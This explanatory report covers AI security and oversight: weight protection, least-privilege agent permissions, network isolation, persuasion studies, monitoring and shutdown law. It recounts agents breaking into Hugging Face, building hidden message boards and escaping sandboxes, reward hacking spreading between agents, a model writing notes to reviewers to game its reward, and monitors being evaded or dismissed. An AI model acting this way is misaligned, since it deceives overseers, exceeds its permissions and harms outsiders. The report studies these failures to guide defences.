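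Reducing standing access, which stays open whether or not anyone needs it, helps for a similar reason. Suppose an engineer works with the weights for two hours a month. Anyone who takes over her account can use permanent access at once. If she instead has to request access each time and it lapses afterwards, the intruder can use it immediately only about 0.3% of the time and must otherwise submit a request that somebody may question. Anthropic reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

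The last barrier is a limit on how fast data can leave. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this too, with some considering it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. A service that generates 100,000 tokens a second sends out roughly 400 kilobytes of text a second. If its connection were capped at that rate, copying a terabyte of weights would take about a month, even if the thief used the whole connection and customers received no answers. Research clusters are harder to limit because researchers regularly move whole copies of a model between machines, so a theft can look like ordinary work.

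Protecting the weights does not protect the knowledge of how to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the methods behind a leading model can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. A rival who learned these methods would still have to pay for training, so secure weights would delay the rival, though for less time than if the methods had stayed secret.

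### Where the companies stand

Leading companies rarely say which of RAND's levels they have reached. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) comes closest by recommending a level for each kind of dangerous capability. For models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and a team that looks for intruders around the clock. It recommends SL3 once AI has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 once AI can replace any of Google's teams that work on improving AI.

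These are targets, not ratings of the company's present security. The framework also lets Google DeepMind accept a lower level if the company judges its protection adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models no better. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the higher standard for misuse but criticises the reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* criticises the leading companies more broadly, saying their safety frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

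The choice of SL2+ for cyber capabilities is debatable. Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model with these capabilities, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the harm from a theft. It therefore doesn't think higher security is worth the cost. It published this reasoning three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident makes it harder to be confident that defenders will adapt in time, although Hugging Face cut the agents off within days.

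OpenAI announced stronger weight protections and encryption in August, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It also restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI described the weight protections only in general terms, as one would expect of security measures, so outsiders cannot rate them on RAND's scale.

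Independent estimates differ. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies broadly at SL3, which would stop criminals and insiders but not a determined state. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still had weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. A company that allows this falls short of SL2. Security may vary between companies, or between copies of the same model.

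There is more agreement about the top of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice does not reach SL5 and probably won't before AI can automate AI research. The weights would then be most valuable to a rival state when nobody could reliably keep that state out. Some SL5 measures affect how companies build data centres and could take years, so a developer can't wait until it has such a model to start.

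### What an agent needs for its task

The security specialist ekr (2026), in a working paper on AI security policy, writes that nobody knows how to completely secure an agent that reads material from strangers. The best current practice is to assume that the agent will misbehave and to limit the damage, mainly through least privilege.

The wholesaler whose agent paid invoices twice could start again by giving a new agent a smaller job, which is to read each emailed invoice, match it to an order and prepare the payment. The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent the finance director's login. Giving it only the access the job needs takes longer, because somebody has to work out what that access is.

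| | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| **Email** | Read and send from the director's mailbox | Read one folder of incoming invoices |
| **Supplier records** | Read and change everything | Read orders and account numbers |
| **Bank** | Make any payment | Prepare drafts of up to $5,000, only to accounts already on file |
| **Internet** | Any website | Only the service that runs the model |
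| **Credentials** | One key, valid for a year and shared with other agents | Its own key, valid for ten minutes and one invoice |
| **Activity log** | Can edit it | Cannot edit it |

Now suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with a note saying that all suppliers have moved to a new bank, and the agent takes the note as an instruction. With broad permissions, this one mistake can reach:

- the bank details of every supplier, and so every payment until somebody notices
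- the whole balance of the company's account
- staff and customers, through emails in the director's name
- the contracts and personal data in the mailbox, which the agent could send to any website
- the other agents that share its key
- the log that would have shown what happened.

Narrow permissions don't make the agent harder to fool, but they greatly reduce the harm the same mistake can do. It can now produce only one draft payment of up to $5,000, to an account the wholesaler already had on file, and a clerk still has to approve it.

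The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's privileges. The attacker's payments then appear in the records as the work of a trusted agent, which delays detection. The agencies call this a "confused deputy", because somebody without authority gets a more powerful agent to act for them.

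They therefore recommend that each agent have its own identity in a register of approved agents, and that other systems refuse any agent that isn't in it. A central service should check the agent's authority at every request, because permission granted at start-up may be out of date an hour later. For sensitive actions, the agent should get a credential just before it acts and lose it immediately afterwards. It should never be able to extend its own privileges. Short-lived keys add little if the agent can renew them freely, which is why the narrow version ties each key to one invoice.

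OpenAI's research network lacked some of these limits. By design, many of its research workloads shared one credential for the internal service that supplied software packages. The agents only needed to fetch packages, but OpenAI found that the credential also let them leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI removed the credential from new research workloads in early July. Read-only credentials would probably have prevented this first message board, although agents later found another way to communicate.

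Narrow permissions take up staff time. If the wholesaler receives 60 invoices a day and the clerk spends a minute on each draft, the work takes her an hour. The wholesaler could let the agent pay invoices under $500 without the clerk when they match an order. If 50 of the 60 qualify, the clerk's work shrinks to ten minutes, but an agent that makes the same mistake all day could misdirect up to $25,000. The wholesaler therefore needs to limit the daily total as well as each payment.

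### No internet unless the job needs it

An agent that can reach the internet can reach other people's computers, so developers have begun to allow a connection only when a task justifies it. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and staff list the exceptions. If they forget one, a job stops working and its owner complains. The opposite approach is to allow everything except a list of forbidden destinations, but then nobody notices a missing entry until an agent uses the gap.

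By default, Anthropic allows outside cyber tests only one connection, to the service that runs the model. A tester who needs more must work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its limits. Inside its own network, Anthropic requires services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, so that an intruder in one service can't simply pose as another.

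OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection before the Hugging Face break-in, but they could reach a shared service that had one. The company's new rules for high-risk work therefore forbid indirect connections as well. Such work may use only a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web pages. The work must run in a stronger sandbox, with a second, independent set of network controls outside it. OpenAI has also added controls to keep workloads from changing their own boundaries. It designed these protections so that one compromised workload or service would not be enough to open a route to the internet.

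Even so, the agent that questioned a public chatbot in September got out about a month after OpenAI described these controls, so the controls did not yet reliably seal the network. They may still have made escape harder, and OpenAI was right to plan for a barrier to fail.

### Why protection was weaker inside the companies

Many of these companies' own researchers used the models with fewer safeguards than the public did. This was partly because of the need to measure a model's full abilities, but several other reasons had less to do with testing.

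Company rules had mostly addressed misuse by customers. Google DeepMind's framework still requires measures against misuse only when models are used externally. The company considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. This is reasonable if the danger is a person with bad intentions, because a company knows its employees much better than its customers. However, an honest researcher can also start a test in which an agent does harm. To address that danger, the framework separately requires safeguards for high-risk internal use once a model reaches certain capabilities.

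Researchers also need a less restricted environment than customers do. Their agents run code, install software and sometimes browse the web. OpenAI says its earlier controls balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. It mainly monitored internal coding agents and the training of its leading models, which it considered the riskiest activities, and did not monitor every run in which a model had tools.

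Anthropic had a similar blind spot. In early April, it began a company-wide security effort because it concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The effort led to the default block on outgoing traffic and the cuts in standing access, but Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards.

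Some internal models never become products. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. If a company adds safeguards only as it prepares a release, these versions never get them. The most active agent in the Hugging Face break-in also ran on a model that OpenAI had not meant to release.

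Both companies have since narrowed the gap. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. It accepts that research without the usual product safeguards needs strong isolation instead. That is a sensible general rule, because a tester who removes one protection for a good reason can usually add another that doesn't spoil the measurement. For example, testers can still measure whether a model can break into a target when both are inside a sealed network.

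### What the limits cost

The work takes a lot of staff time and delays other projects. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer. On 18 August, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads to move to more secure systems. Much of the work is rebuilding systems designed for convenience, so a developer that plans the limits from the start should have less to do, though approvals and monitoring will still take continuing work.

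Disconnecting tests from the internet may also make them less realistic, which was AISI's reason for leaving its agents connected. A sealed test could make a model look less dangerous than it is. Testers can restore some realism with copies of websites and simulated companies, but not all of it, since models sometimes recognise a simulation. A live connection may therefore be justified for a few tests, with a person watching who can end the run, but it is much harder to justify for thousands of unattended runs.

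Strict conditions can exclude outside researchers. A large testing company can build a second sandbox and monitor every run, but a university group may be unable to afford this. The developer also decides who qualifies, which gives it a way to keep out critics. Outside scrutiny has been valuable. For example, METR judged Anthropic's evidence less reassuring than the company did. Developers could reduce these problems by hosting tests on their own secured systems and publishing the criteria for access. An independent body would judge disputed applications better than the developer, which has an interest in the outcome.

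Restricted access also gives power to those who have it. A bank with Mythos 5 can find flaws in its software that a small hospital without the model would miss in its own, and a developer's own staff have the strongest models. OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan for giving defensive tools to trusted users across society, partly because it expects advanced cyber capability to spread beyond a few American companies before long. If so, a narrow release protects people only temporarily, and developers should use that time to help defenders who can't protect themselves. This supports widening access in stages, starting with those who maintain software that many others depend on, while continuing to vet users, because attackers would also benefit from an unvetted release.

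Vetting and weight security have no effect on a model whose weights are already public. RAND says there is no value in protecting particular copies of such a model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* complains that Mythos 5 remains invitation-only while open models it considers equally capable, such as GLM 5.3, are available to everyone. The claim of equal capability is an opinion, and the best open models have generally been some months behind the best closed ones. Restricting access can still be worthwhile if defenders use those months well, but its value shrinks as the gap closes.

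Google DeepMind says that its recommended security levels will have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them. This is true when anyone can get the same capability elsewhere, but it is a poor reason to weaken security for a model that is ahead of all the others. If every company matched its least secure rival, security across the field would fall to that rival's level.

Least privilege still works with open models, because the organisation running the agent sets the limits rather than the developer. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can give it one folder, a short-lived key and no internet connection, as the wholesaler did. These limits won't stop a criminal who runs the same model, but they will contain many of the mistakes the hospital's own agent makes.

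## What can go wrong when people or agents deal with a capable system unsupervised?

Even if a hospital keeps its agent off the internet, staff still read the agent's answers and act on them. Suppose an engineer asks the agent why a backup generator keeps failing, and it recommends a repair that involves switching off an alarm. If he follows the advice, the agent has changed something in the building without a network connection. The advice may be wrong by accident, and nobody else sees it before he acts.

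Contact with an AI system is unsupervised when no monitor or second person can step in. Most everyday use of AI is unsupervised and does no harm. The risk depends on how much the system can influence the person and what that person can do.

### One person and a sealed system

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was arguing with people who wanted to keep a superintelligent AI in sealed hardware, with one text channel to its programmers. They were sure they could refuse to release it whatever it said. Yudkowsky thought it would persuade them and offered to test this in a role-play. He would play the AI, and the other person would play a gatekeeper who alone could release it. They would type to each other in private for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay them $10 in the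 first game or $20 in the second.

After two games, he wrote down a set of rules. The AI player may not offer real money or favours, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper may argue, refuse or drop out of character, but has to keep talking and can't consult anyone. Neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both agree.

The first two gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, both let Yudkowsky out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one and lost two, then stopped, partly because he disliked how he behaved when he started to lose. He has never published the transcripts.

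Three releases in five games are weak evidence. The gatekeepers were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Without transcripts, nobody can tell whether the arguments would have worked on someone guarding a real system, or whether the gatekeepers gave in because they knew it was a game. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other players have had less success. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player reports losing to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

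If the reports are honest, the games refute the narrow claim that a person who has firmly decided to refuse will always keep refusing. They show much less about a well-run laboratory, because Yudkowsky's rules remove its most obvious protection. A commenter on the lost game observed that a real gatekeeper could respond to a plausible argument by thinking about it overnight and asking other people, both of which the rules forbid.

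In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied the same situation without role-play. They examined an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. Even a perfectly sealed Oracle could use its answers to win its operators' trust and persuade them to give it more control. One precaution they discuss is resetting the system after each question, so that it can't build up knowledge of its questioners or strike bargains with them. They consider an Oracle safer than an AI that is free to act, but still potentially dangerous.

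Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations instead of resetting, because people find this useful. Limiting the length of answers also makes a system less useful. A bare yes or no leaves little room for persuasion, but it omits the reasons the engineer would need to check the advice about his generator.

### Persuasion in experiments

Researchers can measure how far present systems change people's minds, though they can't test a superintelligent Oracle. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

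The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved opinion 5.9 points less than the AI. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none of the 275 beat the AI's average.

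In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. This suggests that the AI's advantage extends beyond changing opinions to persuading people to give away money, although £1 is a small sum.

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come mostly from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had been coached on its methods. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. This somewhat supports limiting an Oracle's answers, but the limited AI was still as persuasive as a champion debater.

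In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is useful but may be hard to apply here, because the unrestricted AI made two or three factual claims a minute in a typical conversation of about 14 minutes, faster than most people could check them. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

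The effects faded with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. This decay is reassuring for an election several months away, but much less so if the persuaded person approves something irreversible the same afternoon.

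People in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to daily life, randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

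Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. That is probably right for voters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence of strong persuasion outside studies, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could use these systems. This counts against the danger but doesn't rule it out, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot.

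Unlike a voter, an operator who reviews an AI system's work has to read the system's case as part of the job, so the result for the open conversation may be the more relevant one. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people auditing it, but their participants had no duty to resist and nothing to lose by agreeing. The persuasion results make the gatekeeper's problem more plausible, but they don't measure it, and no experiment here shows that a model could talk a trained operator into breaking a safety rule.

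Warnings protect people a little against persuasion by AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning gave some protection to participants who read it before talking to an AI that tried to change their views. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested more specific information on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. A simple label had little effect. Telling people that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them, and showing them the exact instructions, reduced persuasion by an estimated two points or more on every issue.

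Disclosing a chatbot's instructions is easy, and it works when a person has told the chatbot what to argue for. It can't reveal an aim that the model acquired in training, because that aim would not appear in the instructions.

### Delusion and dependence

A chatbot can also harm a user without trying to persuade anyone. If a man tells it that he has discovered a secret code in the news and it responds with enthusiasm, he may become surer of the idea each night, whereas a friend in the room might have questioned it.

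*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300, often because the model confirmed a theory that had no support. Users tended to rate conversations with this kind of potential more highly than others, so a company that judges its chatbot by user ratings could miss the problem or make it worse. The study measured the potential for harm and could not determine whether most users came to believe something false or acted on it.

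OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. More than a billion people now use AI. If the same rates applied to a billion weekly users, 700,000 people would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million would show signs of heightened attachment.

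We can't tell from those totals how many people chatbots have harmed. About three people in a thousand have schizophrenia, so a service with a billion users will have many who were already ill. Some of them may find the chatbot helpful. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how these people would have fared without the chatbot.

It is similarly unclear whether heavy chatbot use makes people emotionally dependent. In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. Participants who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use chatbots more, or both may be true.

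Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. The states have yet to prove their allegations, and proving harm to particular users would not show how common such harm is.

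A rare harm can still justify some supervision when so many people are exposed to it, but people can't do most of the supervising. If a billion people each had one conversation a day and a reader needed a minute for each, the work would take about two million people working eight-hour days. Reading every conversation would also be an extreme invasion of privacy, since many users tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. It would be more reasonable to check conversations automatically for signs of a crisis and have people review a small number of flagged ones, under strict rules about who may see them.

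### Agents left with one another

Agents can influence one another as well as people. Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads between agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting past an automatic check without doing the task properly, much as a programmer might write code that gives the right answer only for the examples in the test. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, many of which could see a shared record of their teammates' work.

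When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Other agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop others from copying it. In experiments that changed only the label, nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, and most copied one marked as rejected. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new work. Agents later worked on a different problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

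The shared record matters partly because cheating can spread through it like an epidemic. Suppose *n* agents see each cheat and a share *c* of them copy it. Each cheat then leads to *n* × *c* more, and cheating grows when this number is above 1. If 94% copy, two readers are enough for cheating to grow (2 × 0.94 = 1.88). If rejection reduces copying to 34%, three readers are just enough (3 × 0.34 = 1.02), and in a record that 30 agents read, each rejected cheat would lead to about ten more. Deleting a cheat from the record reduces *n*, which may work better than leaving it there with a warning.

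This simple model somewhat overestimates the spread, because some of those agents would have cheated anyway and a group eventually runs out of agents to influence. Vaid also tested networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see only its neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Limiting whose work each agent can see may therefore slow the spread.

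Google DeepMind saw both cheating and resistance to it in a group of 100 agents. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, were given 71 mathematical problems to prove and clearly told not to cheat. They could communicate through a public message board and private messages, and they shared a library of accepted proofs. One agent found a weakness in the proof-checking program. Because the library added accepted work automatically, other agents could see and use the method.

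Some agents objected and, without human prompting, examined suspicious proofs, warned others, organised boycotts, filed complaints and proposed repairs, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* (2026). The researchers concluded that denying agents a legitimate way to communicate encourages them to find one that nobody watches. They recommend giving agents a channel that people can monitor and audit.

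OpenAI's experience partly supports this. Its agents were supposed to work alone, but they built a message board that staff took weeks to understand. However, an approved channel doesn't stop agents from opening another, and it can spread a cheat faster, as the shared library did. The channel is most useful when someone reads the complaints, since reporting a broken checker protects nobody if the report goes unread.

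Being in a group can also weaken an individual agent's restraint. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the line "We should obey collective" from the written reasoning of one of OpenAI's agents. The agent first delayed, then apparently accepted an argument for trying an experiment that would make its own run fail. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this behaviour, so developers who plan to run agents in groups also need to test them in groups.

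### A second person

The simplest remedy for the gatekeeper's problem is to involve somebody else. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. If a decision required two such people to agree, and the AI persuaded each independently, both would be persuaded about 23% of the time, and all three of a group of three about 11% of the time. These percentages come from opinions about policy and would not carry over to releasing a dangerous system, but they show how quickly requiring agreement can reduce the risk.

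A second person adds little protection if an argument that convinces the first nearly always convinces the second, because the chance then stays close to 48%. The two people should therefore reach their judgments separately, and ideally only one of them should talk to the system. The other can read the proposed action and the evidence for it without having spent two hours in conversation. Anthropic saw something similar with models. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had no task to finish judged the evidence from its PyPI attack better than the copy carrying out the attack.

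The second person also needs enough time and knowledge to disagree. In the UK test where an agent used invented identities to press for approval of malicious code, the maintainer who refused knew the project well. A tired reviewer with 200 requests to get through might have approved it. Managers should check how often the second person refuses and whether those refusals were justified, rather than counting signatures.

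### Records and samples

Often nobody has time to approve an agent's actions as they happen, so the organisation records them for later review, and many organisations can read only a sample. Suppose misconduct occurs in 6 runs and reviewers read a random 1% of all runs. The chance that they read any of the 6 is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. Reading 10% raises it to about 47%. Anthropic's first search found 6 break-ins among 141,006 runs, so a small random sample would very probably have missed them all.

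A targeted sample of runs is more useful to review than an untargeted one. An automatic scan can pick out runs that reached an outside address or used an unexpected password, and people can then read those. This works only if the scan looks for the right signs and the agents cannot alter the record.

Investigators also have to rely on AI when records are very large. The three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol for AI help, one of the models whose agents had taken part in the break-in. Mother Jones reports that the investigators did not notice the model lying in its analysis but were "not confident we would have detected it". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the assisting agents this time, but thinks that will probably change.

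Investigators can reduce this dependence by giving the same transcripts to models from different developers, checking a random selection by hand, and confirming the most important events from network logs that no model wrote. Different models may still miss the same things, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a firewall log.

### Live monitors

A live monitor may be able to prevent an incident that a record could only explain afterward. OpenAI estimates that its extended monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, which is evidence that there were detectable warning signs. The estimate doesn't establish how well the monitoring would perform on an unfamiliar attack.

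People can also overrule a monitor that is right, as Anthropic's reviewers did with some warnings about flawed training environments. Those environments stayed in use too long, and Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Stricter criteria should help, but they will also increase the reviewers' workload, and overloaded reviewers have a reason to dismiss warnings quickly. A developer could have a second reviewer recheck a random sample of dismissed warnings to estimate how often the first reviewer was wrong.

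Training can undermine supervision more subtly, by teaching a model habits aimed at whoever judges its work. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also added caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model that had not yet learned these habits.

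The same thing could happen with a live monitor, since penalising a model for cheating can teach it to cheat more subtly, and the developer can't tell from the monitor alone whether it has. Anthropic therefore modified the monitor it uses in training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. It also tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because this could teach the model to hide what it is doing. It accidentally trained on this reasoning in some runs, and has since added technical protections to make that less likely.

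Monitors that read a model's reasoning are useful partly because models have so far written down much of what they are doing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor. A monitor tested on last year's model may not work as well on the next one.

Some monitors depend less on how openly the model explains itself. For example, a default block on outgoing traffic works even if the agent explains nothing. But it can't detect whether a permitted message is deceptive, so an organisation still needs some way to check what messages say.

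### Matching supervision to the stakes

Supervision takes time and money and reduces privacy, so it makes sense to concentrate it where a mistake would be serious. How much supervision an operator needs depends on what the system can do, how many people or agents it can influence, and whether anyone can reverse the result. The table gives some reasonable starting points.

| Situation | What could go wrong | Supervision that fits |
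|---|---|---|
| An adult asks a chatbot to explain a tax form | A wrong answer, usually easy to correct | Automatic checks for signs of a crisis; an easy way to report problems |
| A person confides in a chatbot for hours every day | Growing dependence or a false belief that nobody questions | Checks across many conversations, with the user's privacy protected; a route to human help |
| An agent prepares a company's payments | Limited losses, many of them recoverable | Human approval above a set amount; a log the agent can't edit |
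| Hundreds of agents share a long project | A cheat or error that spreads | Live monitoring of messages as well as actions; removal of cheats from shared records; someone on duty who can stop the group |
| Testers measure a new model's ability to attack computers | Serious harm to outsiders | A sealed network; a live monitor that can end the run; a person watching |
| Operators take critical advice from a system they can't fully check | Irreversible harm through a person who trusts the advice | Separate review by people who haven't talked to the system; a delay before anyone acts |

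A more capable system needs more supervision because it can do more damage with the same permissions and because its work is harder for a person to judge. Adding reviewers solves only part of the second problem. Ten people who can't tell whether a repair to a power station's software is safe are not much better than one. When reviewers can't judge the repair, the operator should narrow what the system may change or test the repair on a copy of the station's systems first. If neither is possible, the operator should leave the repair to people.

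Operators also need to know how much misconduct their supervision misses. They can estimate this by planting known examples among ordinary records and counting how many the monitors and reviewers catch. If they catch 85 out of 100, the miss rate is about 15%. If they catch all 100, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 planted examples without a miss. These estimates are probably optimistic, because real misconduct by a capable model may be harder to spot than the examples operators think to plant.

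## Who should have the legal power to force a shutdown?

A reviewer who catches a model misbehaving needs someone with the authority to stop it, normally the company that runs it. But in June 2026, an order from the US government led to the worldwide withdrawal of two commercial models, although Congress had passed no law for that purpose.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government sent it a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

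A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including competitors', could identify the same flaws. The company objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its comparison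 with other models is a relevant test of how much danger the bypass added.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the intervening work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

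The order took effect within hours, but it was a poor tool for stopping a dangerous model. It restricted who could use Fable and Mythos, and became a general shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart. Even then, American employees could still run the models inside the company. If officials had believed the models might escape human control, they would have needed a different order.

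LawAI, a legal research organisation, criticises the process even assuming the decision was justified. It argues that the government was apparently caught by surprise, relied on powers designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The company and its critics in government may therefore disagree more about the rules for using this power than about whether it should exist.

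### A duty to keep a working switch

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, argues for legislation on the simpler ground that AI companies have no legal duty to maintain a way to shut down their own systems, as Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports. The events of 2026 support his concern. OpenAI took ten days to shut down the last known model after the Hugging Face break-in, and a September training run continued after staff expected it to stop automatically. A legal duty would require companies to prepare for a shutdown, though it would not guarantee a faster one.

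Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would apply to companies that sell access to covered models and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A model is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current prices. Companies would have to be able to cut off a user, stop the model from answering requests and shut it down completely. They would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days.

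The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents would include sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the department would check that it had obeyed the order.

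The AI Kill Switch Act carries a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident. The incident gave the sponsors a powerful example, but they were already working on the bill. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) nonetheless reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to the incident.

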